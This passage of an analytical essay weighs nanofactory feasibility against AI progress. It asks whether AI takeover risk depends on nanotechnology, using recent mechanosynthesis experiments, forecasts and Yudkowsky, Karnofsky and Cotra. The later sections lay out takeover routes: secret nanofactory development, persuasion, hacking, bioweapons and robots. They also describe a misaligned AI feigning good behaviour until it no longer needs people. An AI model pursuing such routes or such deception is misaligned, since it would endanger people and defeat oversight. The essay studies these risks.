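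That outcome bears on an old dispute about why the field had moved so slowly. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether the technology was feasible and how to develop it, while Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science. Both were partly right. Once the company had money and a chosen route, it got results that nobody had published before, but at the end of the planned time it was still far from commercial production.

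### What laboratories have built

The experimental history begins in 1989, when Don Eigler of IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM". The microscope measures a tiny electric current between a sharp tip and a surface. Eigler used the tip to slide the atoms over very cold nickel, where weak attraction held them in place. A nanofactory would have to form covalent bonds, the much stronger kind in which atoms share electrons.

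Japanese researchers came closer in 2003. Using only mechanical force, they pressed a microscope tip against a silicon surface to pull out a single atom, then put an atom back into the gap. In 2008 a team that included two of the same researchers exchanged tin and silicon atoms one by one to write the letters "Si" at room temperature. These experiments made and broke chemical bonds, but the patterns were only one atom deep.

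Zyvex, a Texas company, was founded in 1997 to build an assembler like Drexler's. It now offers equipment that uses electrons from a microscope tip to knock hydrogen atoms off silicon in precise patterns, a technique with applications in quantum computing research. The technique controls individual atoms, but it is still a long way from building machinery.

The researcher who proposed the three-level scale of APM reviewed the field in 2022 and roughly guessed that $10–100 million a year was going to well-directed work, most of it at Zyvex and Canadian Bank Note, and that 35 years of research had made perhaps 10 percent of the progress needed. At that rate, the rest would take another 315 years. The researcher expected faster progress and guessed a median arrival date of 2110, if advanced nanotechnology is possible at all. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*,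 Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) also found that development was in its early stages, with uses confined to specialised fields.

The Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has since published the best evidence so far that mechanosynthesis works. It grew out of a private firm called Nanofactory Corporation, which Damian Allis, now a principal scientist at CBN, joined in 2008. Canadian Bank Note acquired the firm in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on Allis's website. For years the researchers filed patents instead of publishing papers. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* announced their first experimental paper on the tools in August 2025. Freitas and Merkle, who had spent two decades on the theory, co-authored the three main papers that followed, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the work.

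An ordinary microscope tip is a poor tool because its exact shape is hard to control. The company's researchers reversed the usual arrangement. They scatter specially made molecules over a silicon surface, where some stand upright on three legs. The researchers hold a small silicon chip with a flat end above these molecules and build the structure on it. Each upright molecule works as both a microscope tip and a tool, and holds a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom.

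Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they move the carbon pair onto the chip:

1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip's hydrogen-covered surface, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond.
2. They knock the iodine atom off the tool with a voltage, away from the building site.
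3. They line up the tool with the exposed silicon and switch off the voltage.
4. They bring the chip towards the tool and back again, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time and taking an image after each attempt.
5. They stop when the image changes, because this shows that the end of the tool has changed.

On the last approach, the carbon pair bonds to the silicon. Pulling the chip away then breaks the pair's bond to the tool. Cowie and colleagues repeated the operation with fresh tools until nine pairs formed an X. They also added a second pair to one already on the chip, producing a four-carbon chain in an arrangement nobody had reported before. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (about −269 °C).

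The company's next paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), used the same tool on bare silicon. The tool was much less reliable there, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead of leaving carbon behind. The team had calculated that the two carbon bonds that could break differed in strength by only about half a percent, so they could not reliably predict the result from theory. They then designed a tool for removing silicon, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon to strengthen the tool's hold on the carbon pair. The new tool removed silicon every time they tried it in the standard position.

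| Operation | Successes | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the pair next to it | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | 47–61% |
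| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% | 98–100% |

These results weaken Smalley's case against mechanosynthesis. The list of reactions that he and Drexler argued about now includes removing hydrogen and silicon, and adding carbon to both silicon and carbon. The redesigned tool also supports Drexler's reply that if a reaction gives the wrong product, chemists can change the conditions. But the list is still short and contains none of the many steps needed to build a working gear or bearing.

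The success rates are also far too low for a factory. The first four operations in the table, done in order, produce a pattern of eight carbon atoms. If their failures are independent, the sequence should succeed about 70 percent of the time. A part that took 1,000 steps, each with a 97 percent chance of success, would come out perfect less than once in a trillion attempts. Removing silicon worked in all 163 attempts, but that is too few to rule out a true failure rate of about 2 percent.

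A machine that could detect and repair most of its mistakes would not need to perform every reaction perfectly. Blue and colleagues made one such repair when they removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier operation had left on the surface. To approach Drexler's million operations a second, however, a machine would have to detect and repair mistakes without stopping for a person to interpret an image.

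The results also call for caution because everyone who wrote the June paper works or used to work for the company, which owns patents on the method and keeps the underlying data private. Both papers are preprints, released before formal peer review. The team supports its interpretation with simulations and repeated measurements, but confirmation from another laboratory would make the results much more convincing.

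The Canadian team has arguably reached Phoenix's first milestone, the precise assembly of molecules under digital control, though only on a very small scale and 21 years after he thought it was close. The second milestone, machines that build more of their own kind, still looks remote. The team makes its tools by ordinary chemistry and has not used them to build another tool.

The soft path has received new public money too. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to launch a programme of about £50 million in February 2026, according to Jayapurna's *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis*. According to ARIA's *Universal Fabricators*, 11 teams will use proteins as manufacturing tools to assemble advanced inorganic and composite materials. Drexler's route also uses proteins to make the first harder materials, but the ARIA programme is meant to develop scalable processes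 for making materials, which need not involve a machine that positions molecules. ARIA is looking for specialists to help its teams test membranes, which suggests that the first products may be ordinary.

None of this changes the 2022 funding estimate by much. That estimate included the Canadian project, which averaged about US$34 million a year on its original five-year plan. Even if all of ARIA's money counted as nanofactory research, annual spending would probably remain below or close to $100 million.

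### Where AI stands

AI has improved on difficult tests much faster than people once expected. In November 2023, "GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark" introduced a set of very difficult science questions. Specialists answered 65 percent correctly, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered 39 percent. By September 2024, a newer OpenAI model had beaten the specialists on the hardest part of the set. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Such tests exaggerate how useful a system is, because most jobs don't consist of short questions with known answers.

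Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ widely. Brockman expects it within a couple of years, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 is now near the middle of the forecasts made by AI company leaders. Marcus thinks that language models are the wrong foundation, in which case nobody can predict a date from their progress. The largest survey of AI researchers, from late 2023, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in a similar survey a year before. Its median for the full automation of every occupation was 2116. The two questions are very similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

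Company leaders have a financial interest in short timelines, and the survey is old for such a fast-moving field. But AI does not need to arrive in the next few years to come first. The 2022 review gave a 1 to 2 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI before it. Combining the review's median date of 2110 with a 50 percent chance that the technology is possible gives about a 25 percent chance that it exists by then. So even if human-level AI did not arrive until 2110, a nanofactory would have only about a one in four chance of arriving first.

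The Canadian results came after those guesses and are a reason to raise them. Doubling them would give a nanofactory a 2 to 4 percent chance by 2040 and a 50 percent chance by 2110. Someone who expected AI in 2110 would then consider the two about equally likely to arrive first, but anyone who expected AI within twenty years would still consider it far more likely to arrive first. The figures for 2110 also overstate nanotechnology's chance of arriving first, because they include futures in which AI helps to develop it.

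### Why AI pays its way

AI receives far more funding than advanced nanotechnology. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at about $250 billion in 2024, between 2,500 and 25,000 times the 2022 estimate for work towards advanced nanotechnology. Much of that money went into applications that will not bring human-level AI closer. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million, comparable to the budget of the entire Canadian project.

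AI attracts so much money because a partly successful system can already be sold. OpenAI began selling access to a language model in 2020. Its models were often wrong, but some customers could still use them to draft advertisements or summarise documents. Each later model could do more jobs, so more people paid for it, and by 2024 the company had revenue of several billion dollars a year. Developers could also begin with hardware that already had a market, such as the video game chips that AlexNet ran on.

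AI companies have spent far more than they have earned, and investors have paid the difference because they expect much larger profits later. If those profits don't come, investors could stop funding the work before anyone builds human-level AI. Even then, existing systems would remain useful, and companies would have a reason to make them cheaper and somewhat better.

A partly successful nanofactory has almost no value as a factory. A machine that places 18 carbon atoms at 4 kelvin can put a particular pattern at a chosen spot, but ordinary chemistry could make anything else it produces more cheaply in bulk. The technology's great economic promise depends on making cheap products in large quantities, which requires machines that are fast, reliable and able to make more machines. Investors would therefore have to pay for most of the development before seeing much return.

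This explains why a company that prints banknotes became the main backer. A security feature can be valuable even if it weighs almost nothing. Ottawa Business Journal gives the example of microscopic material, embedded in a banknote, that only a special scanner could detect. But even this market is a long way off. If a feature needed a million one-minute operations, a single copy would take almost two years. The company would need much faster machines, or a way to reproduce the feature without building each copy atom by atom.

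Other early uses lead researchers away from the goal. Zyvex found customers in quantum computing, who need precise patterns on silicon and have no use for an assembler. On the soft path, protein designers can make medicines and industrial enzymes without a positioning arm made of protein, so a company has little commercial reason to build one. Commercial success can improve the tools of nanotechnology for decades without anyone combining them into a nanofactory.

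AI developers also get faster feedback than mechanosynthesis researchers. They can train a small model in days, test it on thousands of problems, and train a larger one if the idea works. Competitors can see the published results and try to beat them. A mechanosynthesis team may spend months making a new tool molecule before learning how it behaves on a surface. Mistakes can go unnoticed for longer because few laboratories have the equipment to repeat the work.

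Both fields have unsolved problems, but the nanofactory has more of them, and they depend more on one another. AI researchers do not know whether their present methods can produce systems that work reliably for long periods and learn from experience as people do. Human brains do both, so we know it is physically possible. Nanofactory developers need reactions that almost never fail, a way to reload tools, and moving parts that survive constant use. They must then combine all of these in a machine that can make another machine. Failure at any of these stages could stop the project, and there is no existing machine from which we could conclude that all of them can be achieved together.

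### How the order could still change

AI progress could stall. Research funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after results fell short of promises. Each of these "AI winters" lasted less than about ten years. Another pause of that length would probably still leave AI ahead, because a nanofactory is much more than ten years away at the present rate of progress. A stall would also reduce the help that nanotechnology might get from better AI.

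Governments could halt AI for longer. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international ban on the most powerful AI. Such a ban would probably rely on controlling advanced chips and large data centres. Mechanosynthesis uses microscopes and vacuum chambers, so researchers could continue it unless a separate rule stopped them. If a nanofactory would take another 40 years, the ban would have to delay human-level AI until the late 2060s for the nanofactory to arrive first. Successive governments would have to forgo a technology that could make them richer and stronger.

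A secret or unusually lucky advance on the hard path could have the same effect. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought dangerous capabilities were extremely unlikely to surprise someone watching the field closely, unless a government ran a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a programme was. The Canadian project cost little enough that many governments and large companies could afford a similar one.

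The history of that project suggests that the field is hard to monitor. When Open Philanthropy reported in 2015 that there was no focused research programme, Nanofactory Corporation had already been working for at least seven years, though the company may have been too small to count. The government later announced the project and anyone could read the patents, but the first experimental paper did not appear until 2025. A well-funded group could therefore be several years ahead of what the public knows.

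If the published experiments are close to the leading edge, a secret lead of several years would not be enough to produce a finished nanofactory. The group would have had to raise the success rate to nearly perfect, speed up the work enormously and build machines that reproduce. An outside observer could look for smaller signs of progress, such as tools that reload themselves or a part with thousands of atoms in planned positions. Luck could remove some obstacles, for example if a few reactions turned out to be enough for a whole family of machines, but it is less likely to remove all of them.

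Finally, an AI system might be able to develop a nanofactory even if it couldn't do most other human intellectual work. Drexler's idea of technical AI was roughly this, and Brockman's description of progress as "jagged" makes it easier to imagine. A system might design molecules and run a laboratory better than any chemist but still be poor at managing people or learning an unfamiliar job. The nanofactory would then arrive before human-level AI, even though AI had made it possible.

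This is probably the most likely way for nanotechnology to come first, since it requires neither a ban nor a secret. It does require a long enough gap between the two kinds of AI. If the laboratory work took ten years even with excellent automated chemists, AI would have to stay below human level in other important respects for that long. Someone who agrees with Brockman will expect the gap to close too soon, while someone who agrees with Marcus can reasonably expect it to last for decades.

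## Does the danger from AI depend on nanotechnology?

Misaligned AI could be dangerous even if nobody ever builds a nanofactory. Some of the best-known warnings about AI describe a superintelligence that designs its own molecular machinery and, within days, no longer needs people. If nanofactories are impossible, that story is wrong. An AI might still gain power by other means, but it would probably need more time and would depend on human workers until robots could replace them.

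### Rapid infrastructure

A program running in a data centre depends on people to generate its electricity, replace its broken chips and do any other physical work it needs, so it has to wait for them however fast it runs. Yudkowsky (2008) addressed this problem in the published version of the chapter in which he imagined an AI building a nanofactory in about a week. He expected a hostile AI to look for "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to act on the physical world on a large scale and at close to its own speed.

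He used molecular nanotechnology as his example because its basic operations would be very fast and because atoms are plentiful, identical parts from which the machinery could copy itself. An AI that had it would not need robot armies or blackmail, and it could destroy people without hating them, by using the matter they are made of for something else.

Yudkowsky concluded that if the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence could get such machinery soon afterwards, the future would depend mainly on that system's goals. Its makers would have to align it at the first attempt, before anyone else built one carelessly. Laws and professional standards that made accidents rarer would not be enough, because a single failure could be irreversible.

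He also used the idea as a design standard, arguing that engineers should assume an AI will have unlimited power because a system that would hurt people if it had such power is badly designed, whether or not it ever gets it. This is like testing a bridge with a heavier load than it is expected to carry, and it is reasonable advice even if nanofactories are impossible.

### An illustration or a premise?

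Yudkowsky has long presented the molecular route as an illustration. He called it a "concrete illustration" in a version that a reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* pointed to, about ten years older than that 2023 review by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he used it again to explain how a powerful enough AI could stop depending on human infrastructure, and called it a "lower-bound model" of how such an AI would kill everyone.

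He meant by "lower bound" that a superintelligence could do at least as well as the best plan a human can think of, and perhaps far better. He chose nanotechnology because *Nanosystems* had already analysed it in detail. The reasoning is sound if the human plan would work, but a chemically impossible plan sets no lower bound. Open Philanthropy found little consensus about whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible, and anyone who doubts that can fairly ask for a different plan.

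The takeover scenario in the second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, deliberately describes an AI with no general ability to manufacture things with atomic precision. On the book's website, they write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to its argument. The book's *Resources for Chapter 6* adds that the book itself responds to the charge of imagining impossible science-fiction technology.

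They have not given up the forecast, however. They think a superintelligence will probably find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, and that a lead of a few months could then be enough to defeat every rival, human or artificial. A reader can reject both claims and still accept the book's main argument, though the claims probably contribute to its authors' confidence. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions.

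### What the example costs

Some people who share Yudkowsky's concern about AI have wished he would use a different example. *For FAI*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether molecular nanotechnology was the best way to introduce the case for Friendly AI. The writer, who designed new materials for a living, thought this kind of nanotechnology less likely than superhuman AI and objected that including it made the whole story less probable.

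The writer also worried that physicists and chemists, who know how hard it is to control reactions, might stop listening when someone claims that enough intelligence will solve the problem. The writer admitted that hearing about nanobots early on would have been reason enough to dismiss the whole movement as science fiction. Nanobots also seemed unnecessary to the argument, because an AI could take over the way ambitious people do, by making friends, manipulating institutions and killing its enemies.

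A later commenter on the forum suggested a reason for keeping the nanotechnology example. People who imagine an AI fighting with familiar weapons tend to picture a film in which the humans win, while nanotechnology makes the difference in power between the AI and humans obvious. The commenter still thought it better to avoid nanotechnology, because more people seemed willing to give up the film-like picture than to accept Drexler's machines.

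By 2023 the example had done some of the damage that the materials scientist had feared. At least one prominent critic had cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk altogether. In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky described the finished machines as "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase that titotal could not find in any scientific paper and traced to a tweet Yudkowsky posted in September 2021. After the review appeared, Yudkowsky said that he had mostly switched to the term "covalently bonded" bacteria. titotal answered that this was worse, because every living bacterium is full of covalent bonds.

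The science behind the phrase had made little progress too. The Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to have mechanosynthesis working on many parts at once by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all its members worked on theory. Its only experimental group, Moriarty's at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond surfaces, got a few blurred images, and switched to silicon. Moriarty told titotal that researchers can usually restore a blunted microscope tip on the silicon itself, but with diamond they have to move the tip to a metal sample and back.

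Based on this record, titotal guessed that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. titotal also called the field fairly dead and doubted that anyone could yet place even one pair of carbon atoms. CBN Nano Technologies has since placed a pair, though on silicon rather than diamond, so some of that pessimism now looks excessive.

### Could an AI build one in secret?

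The most direct argument about AI risk in titotal's review would hold even if the chemistry were easier. An AI that wanted a nanofactory in order to take over would have to develop it secretly, before it had much power. If it hired people to do the laboratory work, the project would move at human speed and one of them might reveal it. If it used robots instead, people would first have to build a specialised automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. titotal concluded that a nanofactory would be a poor choice of weapon, and that people would have a very good chance of catching an AI that tried to build one.

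One commenter thought this underestimated what AI could do, arguing that a million superintelligences with an obedient country to help them might build the laboratory in about a year and could run far more experiments than people ever have. The commenter guessed that there was a 50 percent chance of some very powerful machine like a nanofactory, but only about 5 percent that it would be made of diamond-like material. Objections to diamond therefore don't apply to every possible design.

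titotal did not expect a million superintelligences to exist any time soon, or to cooperate if they did. The example also has a problem of its own. An AI with an obedient country has already taken power somewhere, so nanotechnology cannot explain how it did so. At most, it could explain how the AI went on to control the rest of the world.

### Other routes to power

In 2013, a reader of *For FAI* gave the standard reply that nanotechnology is one of perhaps a dozen ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage, so ruling it out leaves the others. Philosophers call this kind of argument disjunctive because its conclusion follows if any one of several possibilities is true.

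Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described a way AI could defeat humanity without new technology. *AI could defeat all of us combined* begins with the familiar case of a superintelligence that manipulates people and invents overpowering machines. Karnofsky then considers AI systems that are no cleverer than people but quickly come to rival humanity in numbers and resources. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He argues that we would be right to worry about such people even though they could not touch anything here.

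Such a population could persuade people to work for it, or earn money to pay them. It could break into computers that control money, information or equipment. It might also use biological weapons or take over ordinary robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI takeover as a separate challenge from new destructive technologies, and its list of those technologies includes bioweapons and drone swarms as well as nanotechnology.

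These routes are less speculative than nanotechnology in one respect, because people have already used them and nobody has ever used a nanofactory. People have often gained power through persuasion, money and force, and criminals already make a living by breaking into computers.

But none of the substitutes for nanotechnology does everything that a nanofactory would. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the same machinery is a weapon, a workforce and a factory for computers. Persuasion, money and hacking give an AI control over existing workers and machines. A disease could kill people but could not do their work, such as running power stations. Of the substitutes, only robots could eventually replace human labour, and they need mines, factories and spare parts.

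*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also argues that, without nanotechnology, an AI that wanted to kill everyone would first have to gain control of a country and build a robotic economy. Both stages would take far longer than a week, and a country's industry is much harder to hide than a laboratory.

### How long AI would need people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity and its supply of chips. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* points out that an AI would risk its own survival by doing this before it could run its own supply chain. This gives an AI with long-term goals a reason to wait. An AI without such goals might not care whether it survived, though it would also have less reason to seize power. The paper does not claim that the risk to the AI guarantees human safety, since people sometimes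 kill themselves along with others.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about how long this dependence will last, between Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots for years. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI with enough robots, mines, factories and power stations to maintain itself and grow even if every human died. She thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance in the next 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

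They disagree about robots more than about intelligence. Lee doubts that current robots have good enough hands, and he thinks repairs are a bigger problem than most forecasters realise. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow cannot replace a worker, whose body repairs much of its own damage. Six years ago he expected pavement delivery robots to be everywhere soon. They worked well, and the company that makes them has grown, but they are still not everywhere.

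Lee also mentions skills that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects AI to learn these skills while people are still working there, because companies will pay to automate the work. She adds that very capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error, as people do.

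Cotra sees a second path, in which superintelligent systems use human workers and robots to develop tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. She thinks it is hard to show that this is very unlikely. Lee suspects that it might take decades. Cotra's ten-year forecast relies largely on people automating factories while AI improves. If nanofactories proved impossible, the forecast would keep its main basis but lose one of the ways it could come true early.

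The loss would also be only partial, because living cells work even if Drexler's machines cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some algae copy themselves in less than a day using little more than sunlight. An AI might engineer living things to do work that no natural organism does. But to become self-sufficient that way, it would need organisms that could make and power computers, or replace them. In the discussion of *For FAI*, a biologist expected engineered systems to do some things that life cannot, but thought they would still need a steady supply of nutrients or a lot of outside equipment.

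### If nanofactories are impossible

Someone who becomes convinced that chemistry rules out nanofactories should change some beliefs about AI risk and leave others alone.

| Claim about AI | If nanofactories are impossible | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its makers may fail to align it | Unchanged | This depends on how developers train it |
| A misaligned AI may seek power | Unchanged | Omohundro's argument applies to ordinary computers |
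| It could gain control of governments or economies | Slightly weaker | It could use persuasion, money, hacking and existing weapons |
| It could kill everyone and survive | Weaker until robots can replace people | It would need others to supply electricity and chips |
| It could do without human labour soon after its creation | Much weaker | Building enough robots would take years |
| It could take over the physical world within days | Very hard to support | No other proposed machinery expands so quickly |
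| The first superintelligence will decide everything | Weaker | Rivals and governments would have more time to respond |

An AI may be able to take control much earlier than it can do without people. Lee can imagine an AI that makes all of a society's important decisions while people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. He hopes that people would refuse, but thinks this arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. Such an AI would still need people, but they might have no practical way to remove it.

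A slower takeover gives people more opportunities to notice and stop it, but only if the AI's behaviour reveals its plans. If the AI needs human workers for another ten years, it has a strong incentive to be useful and agreeable until then, so good behaviour during that time would be weak evidence that it was aligned.

The argument that developers must get the first system right on the first attempt also becomes weaker. They might be able to learn from failures, and laws that take years to pass might still arrive in time. This depends on the failures being small enough to survive. An AI that quietly gained control of a large country's government and weapons could leave people with no second chance, even if its methods were ordinary.

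### What a list of routes is worth

Critics can fairly object that a long list of vague possibilities may mislead as much as one doubtful technology. The 2013 comment did not say what the dozen routes were, and it is much easier to list more routes than to show that any one would work. The table shows how much the answer depends on assumptions that such lists usually leave out. The last column gives the result with one route removed, as it would be if nanofactories were proved impossible.

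| Assumption | Chance that at least one of 12 routes works | With 11 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 10% chance, independently | 72% | 69% |
| Each has a 10% chance, but all share one requirement | 20% | 20% |
| Each has a 1% chance, independently | 11% | 10% |

In the second row, the AI has a 20 percent chance of meeting a requirement common to every route, such as avoiding detection for long enough. If it does, each route has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, or 10 percent overall. Adding routes helps little, because the total can never exceed 20 percent.

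The figures are only illustrative. Removing nanotechnology makes little difference in any row, so the disjunctive reply shows that the danger need not depend on it. Removing it would matter more if it were much more promising than the other routes. The reply does not show how large the danger is, since the same list of twelve is compatible with anything from 11 to 72 percent.

A team of analysts examined some of the other routes one at a time and reported in Scientific American that AI could conceivably cause human extinction in more than one way, but that each would be "immensely challenging" and none could happen by accident. The AI would need, among other things, a goal that required extinction, control of the relevant physical systems and the ability to persuade people. These are shared requirements of the kind in the table's second row. The analysis was about extinction, but an AI could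 take power without killing everyone.

Progress on one route might also make others easier. An AI that earned money could hire people, who could give it access to more computers. Yudkowsky made this point in his chapter when he compared gaining power to breaking into a computer system by combining several small weaknesses. If he is right, estimating the danger from each route separately would understate the total.

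More specific descriptions would help settle the matter. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become, but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult it would be for AI to develop nanotechnology or advanced bioweapons. The essay recommends choosing one technology, specifying the AI's abilities and equipment, and estimating how long the work would take. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build a nanofactory in a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. If they could not, the two sides would at least know which further abilities they were arguing about.

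The same method would work for routes that use ordinary technology. Cotra wants somebody to map everything that AI systems depend on and count the people who keep it running. She guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. She would like to track that number because, if it fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to find enough people to coerce or recruit. Advances in ordinary robots alone could reduce it that far.

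## Would it be safer for AI to come first?

It would probably be safer for AI to come first, but only if the AI is aligned and can protect people before anyone misuses a nanofactory. An aligned superintelligence could help to contain nanotechnology, whereas a nanofactory wouldn't obviously help to align an AI. This is a reason to prefer that AI come first, but a much weaker reason to hurry its development. The argument is also weaker if AI leads to a nanofactory so quickly that people have to deal with both at once.

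### Two arguments for the same order

In his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom feared that people would use advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism, but thought that a superintelligence could reduce or eliminate that danger. He also expected someone to build a superintelligence sooner or later if it is possible. People would therefore have to survive both dangers if nanotechnology came first, but might only have to survive AI if superintelligence did. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

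Yudkowsky reached the same order by a different argument in his 2008 chapter. He called the choice something of a trick question, because the answer depends on whether each technology would help people deal with the other, rather than on which is more dangerous. He thought that success with aligned AI should help considerably with nanotechnology, but he could not see how nanotechnology would make AI easier to align. He expected it to do harm, since huge nanocomputers would make AI easier to build without making it safer. By the same reasoning, all else being equal, he would rather face AI before any other technology that carries a catastrophic risk and makes AI neither easier nor harder.

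Yudkowsky also explained why people might struggle to control nanotechnology on their own. Its advocates usually hoped to develop defences before weapons, but a weapon tends to need much less sophistication than a defence against it. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine. Nobody can yet shield against a nuclear explosion, so countries rely on the threat of retaliation, which might not stop a terrorist with a nanofactory.

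A superintelligence might design defences faster than human attackers could design weapons. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also expected an aligned superintelligence to help governments avoid war and foresee the results of their largest decisions. Some of its help could be alarming, because its protection might consist of one side disarming everyone else. In 2003, Bostrom thought a superintelligence could develop weapons that would probably be able to disarm a nuclear power safely.

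Bostrom's argument works even if nanotechnology has no effect on the danger from AI. Yudkowsky's questions show that it could fail if living through the arrival of nanotechnology made people much better at handling AI. It might then be worth facing both dangers, with nanotechnology first.

### The arithmetic

A little algebra shows how much better they would have to become. Let a catastrophe mean one from which humanity never recovers, and define three probabilities:

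- *a* is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if AI comes first.
- *n* is the chance that nanotechnology causes one if people face it without AI's help.
- *a′* is the chance that AI causes one if it comes after nanotechnology.

Suppose for now that an aligned AI removes the danger from nanotechnology completely. The chance of survival is then 1 − *a* with AI first, and (1 − *n*)(1 − *a′*) with nanotechnology first. Nanotechnology first is better only if

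(1 − *n*)(1 − *a′*) > 1 − *a*, which is the same as *a′* < (*a* − *n*)/(1 − *n*).

Suppose the AI risk is 30 percent and the nanotechnology risk is 10 percent. Humanity then has a 70 percent chance of surviving if AI comes first, and a 63 percent chance if nanotechnology comes first and the AI risk stays at 30 percent. Nanotechnology first is the better order only if the later AI risk falls below about 22 percent (0.20/0.90).

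If both risks are instead 10 percent, developing AI first gives a 90 percent chance of survival. Developing nanotechnology first also gives a 90 percent chance of surviving until AI is built, so even reducing the AI risk to zero would only make the two orders equally safe.

| AI risk if AI comes first | Nanotechnology risk | Survival with AI first | Later AI risk must be below | Cut in AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
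| 10% | 10% | 90% | impossible | – |
| 30% | 20% | 70% | 12.5% | 58% |
| 30% | 10% | 70% | 22% | 26% |
| 60% | 10% | 40% | 56% | 7% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 89% | 1% |

In the last row, someone who thinks AI is 90 percent likely to end in catastrophe gives humanity a 10 percent chance of surviving if AI comes first. If developing nanotechnology first raised the chance of surviving AI to just over 11 percent, that would make up for the whole danger from nanotechnology. The people most worried about AI therefore have the weakest arithmetical reason to want it first. By 2022 Yudkowsky was one of them, and at his level of worry the case for AI first depends almost entirely on his judgement that nanotechnology would not make AI even slightly safer.

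He had also said he would prefer *Friendly* AI to come before nanotechnology. People can choose to build AI first, but they can't directly choose for it to be friendly, and they may find out only afterwards whether it is.

### If AI removes only part of the danger

An aligned AI might reduce the danger from nanotechnology without removing it. If *r* is the nanotechnology risk that remains after aligned AI has arrived, the chance of survival with AI first is (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). If the AI risk is the same in either order, AI first is still safer whenever *r* is smaller than *n*, even if aligned AI doesn't remove the nanotechnology risk entirely. But the less an aligned AI helps, the less nanotechnology has to reduce the AI risk for nanotechnology first to be the safer order. The table uses the earlier example of a 30 percent AI risk and a 10 percent nanotechnology risk.

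| Nanotechnology risk left after aligned AI | Survival with AI first | Nanotechnology first is better if the later AI risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 22% |
| 2% | 69% | 24% |
| 5% | 67% | 26% |
| 10% | 63% | 30% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% |

If each technology carries a 10 percent risk when it comes first, and aligned AI only halves the nanotechnology risk, it is safer for nanotechnology to come first as long as the later AI risk is below 5 percent.

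In the last row of the table, AI doubles the danger from nanotechnology. This could happen if AI built a nanofactory that people would never have managed to build, or gave one to a dozen governments at once. The 10 percent figure for unaided nanotechnology includes every future in which nobody builds a nanofactory, and without AI that could be most of them. An AI that solves the chemistry removes the protection of nanofactories being too hard to build. If it doesn't then supply better protection, it can be more dangerous for AI to come first, even though the AI is aligned.

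### Would superintelligence come anyway?

Bostrom's argument depends on superintelligence being more or less unavoidable. If people could build nanofactories and then never build superintelligence, they would face only the danger from nanotechnology, which in the example is smaller than the danger from superintelligence.

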